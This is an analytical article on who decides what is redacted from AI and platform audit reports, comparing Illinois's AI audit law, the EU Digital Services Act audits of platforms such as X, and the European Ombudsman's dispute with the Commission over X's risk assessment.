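# Who decides what is redacted from AI audit reports: the auditor, the audited company or the regulator

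## What is withheld from AI audit reports, and the separate powers involved

In an AI audit, an outside organisation examines an AI developer, or an online platform that runs on algorithms, and reports on whether the company's claims are true and whether it meets the standards that apply to it. The report often exists in two versions. The company, and sometimes the auditor or a public authority, holds the full text, while the public gets a redacted version. Laws and contracts differ on who chooses the redactions and what they must say about their choice.

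### Audits, risk reports and external reviews

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, so that others can trust the claims or know that the organisation meets a standard. For developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems, it also requires the auditor to have deep access to non-public information. Most of the redaction problem comes from this requirement, because an auditor who had read only public documents would have few secrets to reveal.

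The audited company usually picks and pays the auditor. This is the case under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. It will also be the case in Illinois, which in July 2026 became the first US state to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can either itself commission a "skilled person's report" on a platform or have the platform commission one with Ofcom's approval, according to Terzis, Veale and Gaumann's *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024).

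The European and Illinois laws both forbid fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, an audit firm's independence is considered threatened once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its yearly fees, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a threshold. Where no law applies, developers give outsiders access voluntarily, under confidential contracts written for each case, and have considerable influence over what the outsiders publish and when.

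A company's own risk report differs from an audit report because the developer writes it, to argue that the danger from its model is acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote one in 2025 on "sabotage risk", roughly the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk very low but not negligible. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, read drafts with and without redactions, then published its opinion of the argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is an external review, which assesses the company's report and is not itself a report on the company.

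The usage of "audit" is not settled, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The distinction is still worth keeping for redaction, because a company that cuts an audit report is editing someone else's findings about it. When the company cuts its own risk report, the external reviewer can at most comment on the cuts.

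### Grounds for withholding text

Redaction means removing text from the public version of a document and showing readers where it was removed. Laws and contracts differ in the grounds they accept for redaction, but five are common. The examples are hypothetical.

- Trade secrets: how a developer builds the practice tasks on which it trains its models, which a competitor could copy.
- Security weaknesses: an unpatched hole in the servers that hold a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
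- Dangerous technical detail: the step in making a pathogen at which a model's help proved most useful to a novice.
- Personal data: the name of an engineer whom the auditor interviewed.
- Public or national security: an intelligence agency's account of how a foreign state tries to break into AI companies.

Developers already routinely withhold some dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues cite threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which describe step by step how an attacker might use an AI system to build one. Evaluators do much the same. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a piece by its Canadian counterpart that argues for maximum transparency but makes an exception for weapons-related test data, cyber test data and methods of breaking a model's safeguards. The exception is meant to prevent both misuse and contamination,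 which occurs when test questions reach a model's training data and the test stops measuring what the model can do.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The Act does not list personal data separately, so a developer could redact it only under the last of these grounds, where a privacy law applies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different list, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). It would cover security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive material, and information that third parties had shared in confidence. His proposal would also forbid a company to redact a finding merely because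 it is unfavourable.

That prohibition matters because "commercially sensitive" is a looser term than "trade secret". A finding that a developer's safeguards fail is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, since customers may leave over it, but it may contain nothing a competitor could use. Some contracts don't limit redactions to specific grounds. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at the developer OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the terms let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information other than an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

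### Redaction, omission, paraphrase and summary

Suppose an auditor writes that a company's safety filter let through 14 of 40 test requests for help with malware because it does not read text inside images. There are several ways to handle that sentence in the public version of the report.

A marked redaction puts a black bar over the second half of the sentence. Readers still learn the failure rate, and that the auditor found a cause which somebody does not want printed. A silent omission removes the whole sentence and leaves no sign that it was there. A paraphrase changes it to "the filter missed some requests", which is true but much weaker. If the company publishes only a summary, readers may get a line about safeguards with room for improvement, and no full text to check it against.

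Only blacked-out text shows readers where to ask about missing information. Silent omission is nearly undetectable from outside, because readers can't tell whether someone removed a fact or nobody ever wrote it down. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of existing AI evaluation reports, found that most leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model.

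Paraphrase is harder to judge. A careful paraphrase can give the public more information than a blacked-out passage if it keeps the finding and omits only the instructions for reproducing it. But readers who don't know the text has been paraphrased have no reason to wonder what the original contained.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the company publish a summary with the auditor's attestation that it is fair, while the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. The attestation helps with slanted wording but does not give outsiders the evidence, and Charnock and colleagues expect disputes over what belongs in a summary. In their example, a company might press the auditor to leave out a near miss that caused no harm but exposed an important weakness. They also describe two options that disclose less, which are a bare statement that a review took place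 and no public disclosure at all. An "exit clause" in the contract can reduce a planned report to the bare statement, because it lets the company block the findings as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the work.

A document's label can show that a fuller version exists, but it does not give readers access to that version. Among the platform audits that *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists, Pinterest's has "with Redactions" in its file name and the one on Apple's App Store has "non-confidential". *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of such reports, found that the detailed technical procedures were in confidential annexes that its researchers could not access.

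Companies can also withhold material earlier, by never showing it to the auditor. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators in the OpenAI investigation could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Redaction rules don't cover such gaps, because the missing material never enters the report. The auditor can still disclose the gaps, and Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any refusal of access.

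### Who holds which power

To ask who "decides" on redactions is to run together at least five powers, which need not belong to the same party.

1. Proposing a redaction: marking the passage and naming a ground for removing it.
2. Approving it: settling what the public version will contain. Under a rule of approval before publication, nobody may withhold text until someone other than the company has agreed. Under review after publication, the company cuts first and others may challenge it later.
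3. Explaining it: telling readers what kind of material is gone and why. A fuller explanation would also say whether the redaction is material, meaning that the hidden text could change a reader's view of the report's conclusions.
4. Seeing the unredacted version, without which nobody can check the explanation.
5. Overruling or punishing. An authority that overrules a redaction puts the text back. An authority that can only punish may fine the company while the passage stays hidden.

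The fourth power sometimes exists only at the company's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies, quotes one company's promise that it "may" give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies "as necessities dictate". The assessors gave that policy 10 per cent for its use of external auditors, partly because they could not tell which documents the promise covered.

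Illinois's AI audit law shows how widely these powers can be separated. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026); New York had passed a similar audit requirement and then dropped it. The Illinois requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. It starts in January 2028 at the earliest, so no audit report has yet gone through the law's procedure.

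Under the rules the Illinois General Assembly passed, the developer hires the auditor, receives the report, and proposes and approves the redactions. It has 30 days to publish the redacted report with a summary of the findings. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. The auditor sees the unredacted material, but no provision gives it a say over the redactions. The developer may also forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

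Only the state Attorney General can sue over violations, for up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Yet the developer only has to send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these offices do obtain an unredacted copy, the Act exempts it from freedom-of-information requests, but it does not require the developer to hand one over. The developer must keep the full text for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the evidence would still exist if the Attorney General sued during that time.

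The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Act as leaving redactions to the developer's discretion. The Act's wording is somewhat stricter, allowing only redactions "necessary" for a listed purpose. But nobody checks necessity before publication, and an Attorney General who wanted to check it afterwards would start from a document with the relevant lines blacked out, so the two readings may not differ much in practice.

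### Knowledge and interest in the same hands

The audited company knows best how disclosure would harm it. Its staff know which methods competitors have already worked out, which security holes have been fixed, and which two harmless-looking details would together reveal a third. An outsider learns only part of this. For METR's March 2026 assessment of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which Charnock and colleagues describe as the first of its kind, one METR employee spent three weeks on site.

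The audited developer also gains the most from hiding bad findings, which can drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues list reputational and legal risk among the reasons developers hesitate to give evaluators access. The conflict of interest is unusually direct in Illinois, where the General Assembly requires the auditor to describe any material deviation from the law. The developer will therefore be redacting a document that may be evidence against it.

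Legitimate secrets and embarrassing findings are often in the same sentence, which makes it hard to write a rule that protects the secrets and exposes the rest. For example, an unpatched hole in a company's defences should be kept from attackers, but it is also the finding that makes the company look worst. An honest company and an evasive one would redact the same line and give the same reason. Asking for a fuller explanation helps only up to a point, because a sufficiently detailed reason for hiding a secret begins to reveal it. Trade-secret claims are particularly hard to test. Terzis and colleagues warn that companies can assert them with very little chance for outsiders to check whether they have a basis in law.

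## The Digital Services Act: platforms redact their audit reports and justify it to regulators

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that redacts part of its public audit report must justify the redaction to regulators, who hold the full text. The regulators can then check the platform's reason against the redacted passage, although this review takes place after publication.

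The Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, whatever technology they run on, but its audits cover a good deal of AI. The European Commission's detailed audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), deal at length with recommender systems, advertising systems and chat functions built on large language models. Platforms have published two full rounds of audit reports, so readers can compare the rules with what companies do.

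### One report, step by step

The Commission designated X, formerly Twitter, as a very large online platform in April 2023. For its first yearly audit under Article 37 of the Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), X hired FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm. Before hiring, a platform must check that the auditor is independent. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell any in the following 12, and must not have done these audits for the platform for more than ten consecutive years.

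FTI audited X from 17 March to 26 August 2024, according to X's published *Independent Audit*. During an audit, a platform must give its auditor access to data, staff and premises. The auditor then grades compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative.

Under Article 42(4), a platform that receives its audit report must send it "without undue delay" to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For X this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The platform must also publish the report within three months of receiving it, along with its own assessment of the risks its service creates and its reply to the auditor's recommendations. X's reply, the *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), dates FTI's report to 27 August 2024,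 so X had until about the end of November to publish. The Commission's guidance on these publications says that the public should be able to compare a platform's account of its risks with the auditor's findings.

Before publishing, the platform may redact. Article 42(5) lets it remove information when it considers that publication might do any of the following:

- disclose confidential information of the platform or its users;
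- cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service;
- undermine public security;
- harm users.

The wording is generous to the platform. What counts is what the platform "considers", and it is enough that the harm "might" follow. In return, the platform must give the regulators the complete report and a statement of its reasons for removing the information. (Confusingly, the Act uses the same phrase for the notice that a platform sends to a user whose post it takes down.)

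The public does not receive this statement of reasons. There is a decent argument for keeping it confidential, since a platform can be frank with an official who already has the redacted passage, whereas a developer in Illinois must publish its justification and so has good reason to be vague. But a researcher who suspects a bad redaction under the European law has no stated reason to argue against. Researchers have to rely on the regulators to read the statement critically, and Article 42 neither sets a deadline for this nor requires the regulators to publish their conclusions. Requests for the full documents can also fail. The Commission refused a journalist's request for X's first risk assessment, a refusal that the European Ombudsman found to be maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission in refusing to disclose*.

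### Who drafts the public version

Article 42(5) gives the platform the power to remove information, but Article 37(2) makes this less clear. It requires confidentiality about what the auditor learns and adds that, where publication makes this necessary, the audit report and the platform's reply "shall be accompanied with versions" that omit anything that "could reasonably be considered to be confidential". It does not specify who should write these versions.

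One could argue that the auditor should prepare the public version, because the auditor writes the audit report and the requirement appears in a paragraph on professional secrecy in the article on audits. But the same requirement covers the platform's reply, which the platform writes. Perhaps the auditor and the platform are each meant to prepare a public version of their own document.

Who drafts the redacted version matters because the two articles set different standards. Article 37(2) covers only information that could "reasonably" be considered confidential, which an outsider can judge. Article 42(5) lets the platform remove whatever it considers risky on any of four grounds. An auditor drafting under Article 37(2) might therefore leave in a passage that the platform would cut under Article 42(5). The platform would probably prevail, since Article 42(5) deals specifically with publication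 and names the platform, but the wording of Article 37(2) does not settle who drafts.

The Commission's Delegated Regulation does not settle the question either. Recital 6 states that platforms should "in no circumstance interfere" with the audit or its conclusions. Recital 11 rules out contract terms, guidance or incentives that would influence the auditor's choice of methods, analysis or opinion. These rules protect the full report. On publication, recital 14 notes only that the long, detailed reporting templates should not affect Article 42(4) and (5). A platform therefore may not press its auditor to soften a finding, but it may later remove the finding from the public copy if one of the four grounds applies, while regulators still get the auditor's original wording.

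In practice the platform seems to control the public version. X's second audit report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) by the accounting firm BDO, includes a management statement in which X lists publication "in redacted form, where applicable" among its own responsibilities. BDO addresses the report only to X, the Commission and the national coordinator, and forbids reproducing it without BDO's written permission, except as needed for X to meet its duty to publish. BDO does not claim a right of its own to publish the report.

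Auditors also want some information left out. BDO asked that the report omit the names of its team "for privacy purposes", and offered the full list on request. FTI declined to attach documents proving its expertise because the report might circulate without limit, and invited interested parties to write to it. The Commission's template calls for the information in both cases. Some gaps in the published reports therefore come from the auditors, and the regulators' copies may have the same gaps.

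### What the Commission expects of a redaction

The Commission's guidance is a good deal stricter than the wording of Article 42(5). Platforms may redact only exceptionally, and must justify each redaction separately in the statement of reasons. For claims of confidentiality, the Commission applies a test from an EU court case, Bank Austria Creditanstalt. Information is confidential only if it meets all three conditions:

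1. Only a limited number of people know it.
2. Its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to others.
3. The interest that disclosure would harm objectively deserves protection, when weighed against the public interest in publication.

Suppose a platform wants to redact two facts from an audit report. The first is how many messages an account can send per hour before the spam filter blocks it, and the second is that the platform answered only half of its users' complaints on time. Few people know either fact, and disclosing either could do serious harm, since spammers would exploit the message limit and advertisers might leave over the complaints. The third condition distinguishes the two facts because it requires a legitimate interest in secrecy. A platform has such an interest in keeping its filter settings from spammers, but it is hard to see why the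 law should protect its interest in hiding a breach of the law, especially when the audit exists to find such breaches. The condition has much the same effect as Amodei's proposed ban on redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable.

However, the platform does this weighing first, and it has to decide how much its own embarrassment should count. The test also covers only the first of the four grounds. For redactions based on security or harm to users, the Commission asks for clear reasoning on the conditions in Article 42(5) but does not say how serious or likely the harm must be.

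Under the guidance, a platform may not give generic reasons for redacting text or claim that a whole risk assessment is confidential. It should mark removed text visibly, for instance with black bars. It may paraphrase only where "absolutely necessary" to protect information that has qualified as confidential, but the Commission does not ask it to label the paraphrase.

It is unclear how firmly the Commission can insist on all this. Article 42(5) does not mention marking redactions, and the guidance uses "should" for marking them but "must" for giving reasons. If the Commission considers redactions unjustified, it "may" treat them as an infringement. Neither the article nor the guidance describes a procedure for ruling on a disputed redaction and restoring the text.

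According to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for transparency breaches. But those breaches had been under investigation since 2023, before any platform had published an audit report, so the fine doesn't indicate how the Commission would treat an improper redaction.

### The next auditor as a check on redactions

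The law contains another possible check on redactions, which auditors have barely used. The yearly audit covers all the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, including the redaction rules in Article 42, so each auditor has to assess whether the platform followed them. Where a platform has to report something publicly, the Delegated Regulation also requires the auditor to assess whether omissions make the published information misleading. Together, these rules could give every platform a yearly review of its redactions by an outsider with access to the full text.

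In 2024, FTI gave X a positive grade on Article 42(5), relying on X's assurance that its transparency report contained nothing confidential. But Article 42(5) concerns only the audit reports, risk assessments and related documents listed in Article 42(4), not the transparency report, which is a half-yearly account of content moderation. X had not yet had to publish any of the listed documents, so there were no redactions to examine. Google's list of the provisions on which it assessed YouTube's compliance that year stops at Article 42(3).

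X had published its first set of reports by the time of the 2025 audit, so BDO could examine them. BDO gave X a positive grade on Article 42(4) and (5) together. It reported that it had questioned X's staff, inspected the Commission's acknowledgement that it had received the risk assessment, and checked that the reports were online and on time. These steps tested whether X had delivered its documents. BDO did not list comparing a redacted report with the complete one or reading a statement of reasons, so its published account does not show that it tested whether the redactions were justified, though it may have done more than it listed.

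### What is missing from the published reports

Nineteen services published audit reports in the first round, at the end of 2024. The second round followed in late November and early December 2025, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). KPMG (2026), whose parent network also audits platforms under the Act, found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published nothing by December 2025. They were not necessarily late, because the Commission designated them in May and July 2024, and a new service has about 16 months to complete its first audit and another three to publish it. A third round covers 2025–2026 and adds platforms' commitments on disinformation to the audit, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. If the calendar stays the same, those reports are due from late November 2026.

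X's 2024 report runs to more than 320 pages and still has "CONFIDENTIAL" on its cover. The names of X's contact person and all ten members of FTI's team are missing, but the team members' roles and experience remain. The chapters on transparency reporting have only gaps where the template requires the auditor to state what kind of information it relied on as evidence and where it came from.

A more serious gap is near the end of X's published report, where the heading for the analysis of whether X cooperated with the audit has no readable text beneath it. The Delegated Regulation requires every auditor to make this assessment. The redaction could well be material, since a reader deciding how far to trust the positive grades would want to know whether X had obstructed the auditor. The missing analysis may have been favourable, but FTI records elsewhere in the report that X declined to discuss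 its moderators' qualifications in a live session and cited legal privilege when it refused a request for further information about them.

X left many unfavourable findings in the public version. It shows that FTI gave X a negative grade for failing to publish its moderators' qualifications or break down its accuracy figures by language. It also includes FTI's view that X treated accounts with large followings or "verified" status differently from ordinary ones. In the passages described here, X redacted the basis for FTI's judgments more than the judgments themselves.

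The same is true of X's 2025 report, which is much shorter at 86 pages. BDO describes its tests in numbered steps, many of which have a gap where the name of a person or document should be. For example, BDO concluded that X's compliance team was independent of its operations after inspecting a document whose title is missing. Readers can't tell whether it was a detailed record of how the team works or a one-page policy. The title of an internal document may not meet the Bank Austria test, which requires serious harm, but only the regulators can see how X justified removing it.

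The missing names of the auditor's staff are a smaller loss, because knowing them would rarely change a reader's view of the findings. The legal basis for redacting them is a little odd, since the confidentiality ground in Article 42(5) covers information of the platform or its users, not of the auditor's staff. The looser wording of Article 37(2) fits better, and data protection law might too.

The Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to attach its contract with the platform to the report. In X's 2025 report, that appendix consists entirely of the word "[CONFIDENTIAL]". Replacing the whole contract with one word is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidance, which asks platforms to justify confidentiality for specific parts of the text.

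The published audit report on Facebook shows why the contract matters. Its appendix includes contract terms between Facebook's owner, Meta, and its auditor, EY. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found a clause there under which EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. This helps to explain why EY, as he also found, never challenged Meta's own definitions of vague legal terms. If Meta had redacted the appendix, readers would have lost important evidence of what EY's positive grades meant. Readers of X's 2025 report cannot check whether BDO agreed to a similar clause.

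Facebook's report also reveals some of Meta's internal thresholds. According to Holznagel, Meta counts a complaint as handled in a "timely" way if it responds within 72 hours, and suspends repeat offenders for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. Meta could plausibly have argued that publishing the suspension threshold would help offenders stay just below it. It published the threshold anyway, so regulators and critics can now call it too lenient, as Holznagel does.

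A label like Pinterest's "with Redactions" gives little indication of how much is missing. Google put "Non-Confidential Version" in the footer of its reports on YouTube (Google, 2024) and its app store, Google Play (Google, 2025), but the same footer could appear on a report missing one email address or a whole chapter. X published its reply to FTI under the heading "Legally Privileged and Confidential", so a document marked confidential may still be public.

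### Findings that auditors never made

Some of the largest gaps in the reports are disclaimers of opinion, where the auditor gives no conclusion, rather than redactions. In the first round, according to Holznagel, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. The Commission was investigating the platforms on these points, and the auditors reasoned that it might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert counts four services with disclaimers on their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public health or civic debate: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

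The practice of skipping matters under investigation follows a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Albert suspects that the auditors are also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel argues that the Act provides no exception for matters under investigation. He points out that Article 42(5) lets a platform redact the public report but does not let an auditor skip part of the audit. EY also could not blame Facebook for the gaps, since EY stated that the company had cooperated fully.

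The Delegated Regulation gives the auditors some support, because it allows for cases in which an auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, provided that the report explains why. The dispute is over whether a pending investigation creates such a case. Holznagel seems to have the stronger argument, because an investigation does not stop the auditor from accessing the platform's own records, and FTI reached conclusions about X under the same conditions. Albert notes that the Commission has not formally addressed the question.

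If a platform redacts a finding, the finding remains in the regulators' copy of the report, and the Commission can act on it. A disclaimer means the auditor never reached a finding, so the full report contains no more on that point than the public version.

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative grades on the duties concerning systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising contributed to those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

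X hired BDO for the 2025 audit. BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the ones on which FTI had been most critical. Its overall opinion was "negative", but it explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without those ten. So neither the public nor the regulators can learn from the second report whether X had corrected the faults in its risk assessment that FTI found.

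Albert reads X's change of auditor as an attempt to press the "reset button", since BDO's membership of the coalition made its disclaimers predictable. He infers this from the order of events and cites no statement by X about its reasons. Changing auditors is lawful, and he acknowledges that some other EU audit rules require periodic changes. AliExpress also changed auditors in the second round, while the other 17 services kept theirs. Google, for example, reappointed EY.

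The evidence on the independence of the other auditors is also mixed. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and mostly gave positive grades on systemic risk after checking procedures and paperwork. They may have been reluctant to upset a client, or they may have had no settled standard for judging a new kind of duty. FTI's harsher grades for X don't show which explanation is right because, as Holznagel concedes, X may have complied less well than the other platforms.

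The X case establishes that a platform can replace a critical auditor after one audit round, whatever its reasons. It can therefore choose who assesses its redactions the following year.

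## The X risk assessment: the European Commission declines to redo a platform's redactions

The Digital Services Act has no procedure for restoring redacted text, but outsiders may be able to obtain it under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold. The European Commission holds the platforms' reports in full. If it responded to a request by releasing a passage that the platform had redacted, it would in effect overrule the redaction.

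A journalist tried this with X's first risk assessment. The dispute ran from September 2023 to May 2026, mostly as case 1746/2024/MIG before the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. During the dispute, the Commission had to explain what it does and refuses to do about platforms' redactions.

The disputed document is a risk assessment that X wrote about its own service, not an audit report. But Article 42(5) governs the redaction of both, so the Commission's reasoning should apply to audit reports too.

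### Two refusals and a redacted publication

The Commission received X's report on 14 September 2023. Twelve days later Alexander Fanta, of the news outlet Follow the Money, asked for a copy. The Commission refused on 8 November, saying that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests.

Fanta appealed the next day. In *X's DSA risk assessment* (Fanta, 2023), he compared the document to a health inspector's report on a restaurant, which tells customers how well the business protects them. He also argued that the document was not a business secret, because X had written it to inform a supervisor about a public duty, and that an objection from X would not bind the Commission.

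The Commission set itself a deadline of 30 November 2023, which it could extend. In December 2023 it opened a formal investigation of X, partly because it thought the risk assessment inadequate. When it replied on 20 June 2024, it refused access to the report to protect that investigation and X's commercial interests. The delay may not have been deliberate, but it helped the Commission, which maintains that the lawfulness of a refusal depends on the facts at the date of the final decision.

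The second refusal also relied on a "general presumption of non-disclosure", which EU courts allow for certain classes of documents, such as files on mergers and state aid. Under this presumption, an institution can refuse access without checking whether parts of a particular document could be released. The Commission conceded that no court had extended the presumption to investigations under the Digital Services Act, but argued that it applied by analogy because the Commission's investigative powers under the Act are similar to those under competition law.

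Fanta complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024, and the Ombudsman's staff inspected the full report. On 15 November the then Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, gave her preliminary view that the presumption was unreasonable. The European Ombudsman (2024) considered that the dispute still mattered even though X was due to publish within two weeks, because a platform choosing what to publish makes a different assessment from an institution applying the access law, and the two could disagree about a passage.

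X published a redacted version of the report on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed and more than 14 months after the Commission had received it. Fanta objected that X had redacted "key parts".

O'Reilly's successor as European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, issued her *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* on 3 November 2025. She asked the Commission to assess the report individually, including the parts that X had redacted, to release as much as possible, and to give specific reasons for withholding the rest. The Commission declined on 19 February 2026.

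The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May and confirmed the finding of maladministration. Such findings are not legally binding (MLex, *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law*, 2026), so X's redactions stayed in place. They are also fairly rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025* (2026) includes this case among eight findings of maladministration over access to documents, compared with 96 complaints that the Ombudsman closed without remarks.

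### Why the Commission would not rule on the text

In its reply to the recommendation, the European Commission argued that Article 42(5) gives platforms the task of deciding what to remove. Assessing unpublished reports on request would "completely alter the nature" of the provision, because the task would pass to the Commission. The platform might lose its right to withhold confidential information. The access law tells institutions to consult a document's author in doubtful cases, but a platform might not answer. Commission officials would then have to decide themselves which passages could expose a security weakness or endanger users, and the platform could sue over their decision.

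The Commission also expected harm to its supervision of platforms. In an earlier reply, in March 2025, it warned that platforms might not include certain information in their reports at all if it could be disclosed. It also did not want a decision on an access request to prejudge whether a platform had complied with Article 42(5), since it might later have to investigate that question and the platform would be entitled to a hearing.

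This last concern has some force. If the Commission released a page that X had blacked out, describing how X detects networks of fake accounts, it would imply that the redaction was unjustified before any infringement proceedings on the point. The disclosure would also be irreversible, whereas a court can annul a fine.

However, the Commission's argument mostly concerns reports that a platform has not yet published. By November 2025, X's version had been online for almost a year. X had already used its right to redact, and Article 42(5) had required it to send the regulators its reasons. In March 2025, the Commission had said that disclosure after publication could also circumvent Article 42(5) and damage investigations, since each year's risk assessment builds on the last. But in its 2026 reply, the Commission says little about the passages X had removed. It defends the June 2024 refusal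 as correct at the time and refers to the version on X's website.

The Commission also said there was no overriding public interest in disclosure. Under the access law, such an interest can outweigh commercial secrecy or the protection of an investigation. The Commission considered the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance a private interest, like a litigant's wish for documents that would help in court. It said the public interest lay in the correct application of the Act, which the Commission itself was best placed to assess.

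### The Ombudsman's answer

The European Ombudsman mainly argues that a report meant for publication cannot be presumed confidential throughout. Article 42(5) lets a platform withhold certain information from a document that it must otherwise publish. The merger and state aid files in the earlier court cases were different because the laws governing them aimed above all to protect professional secrecy. The deadline for publishing a risk assessment also applies whether or not the Commission is investigating, so legislators evidently accepted that the public might read the report during an investigation.

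Anjinho also pointed out that a blanket presumption could keep the Commission from considering whether to release any part of a report for a long time. Platforms write these reports every year and may cover similar topics each time, while investigations can take years and usually concern only some of those topics.

None of this proves that X redacted too much, because there can be a good reason for every redaction even in a report that is mostly fit for publication. Although her staff had seen the full text, the Ombudsman gave no opinion on individual passages and left that assessment to the Commission.

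The European Ombudsman did not accept that a platform's possible failure to answer a consultation was a good reason for refusal. If it were, she noted, institutions could never release a document written by anyone else. Even when the author does reply, she held, an institution must consider the reply and then make its own assessment.

The access law therefore has the Commission decide whether to withhold a passage, after consulting the platform, while Article 42(5) lets the platform decide on the same passage, though the Commission may punish it for redacting too much. The Commission and the Ombudsman agreed that neither law takes precedence. To reconcile them, the Commission wanted to leave the choice to the platform, while the Ombudsman wanted the Commission to make its own assessment of any document that somebody requests. Her reading seems the better one for a report already published,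 since the platform has by then made its redactions. The Commission's case is stronger before publication, though consulting the platform would address much of it.

The Ombudsman also doubted that disclosure would make platforms less cooperative, because they are legally required to cooperate and face fines if they don't. This answers only part of the concern, because a platform can hand over everything the law requires and still write a blander report if it expects the public to read all of it.

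In March 2025 the Commission also argued that public reactions to a risk assessment might interfere with the auditors who have to analyse it. Anjinho replied that the Commission had itself published preliminary findings against X in July 2024, while the audit was under way. The Commission did not repeat the argument in 2026.

On the public interest, she pointed to identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, all of which large platforms can enable. She could not see how wanting to know whether a platform was controlling such risks was a private matter. Six days after the Commission's reply, the EU's General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, ruled in *Edward William Batchelor v European Commission* (2026). It upheld a refusal to release internal papers about TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under a related law, the Digital Markets Act. The court accepted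 that transparency and sound administration are public interests, but found the applicant's arguments too general to succeed. The Commission's "private interest" label therefore looks doubtful, but Fanta might still have had to show more precisely what good disclosure would do.

### What "has not contested" means

In March 2025 the European Commission told O'Reilly, who had asked, that it does assess platforms' redactions. The Commission examines the version a platform publishes, checks that the redactions stay within Article 42(5) and makes what it called a "substantive assessment". In February 2026 it wrote that it "has not contested" the information X had withheld.

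Together, the two statements show only that the Commission had raised no objection to X's redactions almost 15 months after X published its report, although an outsider may conclude that the Commission checked and approved them. The Commission may have found every redaction justified, thought some excessive but not worth pursuing while it had larger complaints against X, or not finished checking. It describes its general procedure but does not state when it examined X's report, how many redactions it looked at or what it thought of X's reasons.

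In her recommendation, Anjinho presumed that the Commission had already assessed the redactions, and inferred, with some hesitation, that X's version showed everything the Commission thought fit for release. She added that nobody could review this assessment because the Commission had not shared it. In reply, the Commission said only that it had not contested the redactions. It could have said that it had checked each one and agreed with X. It could also have listed the redactions by ground, with a line on each, without revealing what was under them.

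The Commission's two replies are also in some tension. In 2026 it was reluctant to judge which passages were too sensitive to publish, partly because that would mean dealing with highly sensitive material. But in 2025 it said that it already reviews such material when it checks redactions.

The Commission could answer that the two tasks differ. When it checks compliance with Article 42(5), it asks whether the platform was entitled to remove the text, and the article's wording gives the platform a good deal of discretion. An access request would require the Commission to decide whether it would itself withhold the passage. But the Commission also said that the two laws protect similar interests, so officials who had properly checked compliance would already have done much of the work needed to answer the request.

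### Enforcement and the pending court cases

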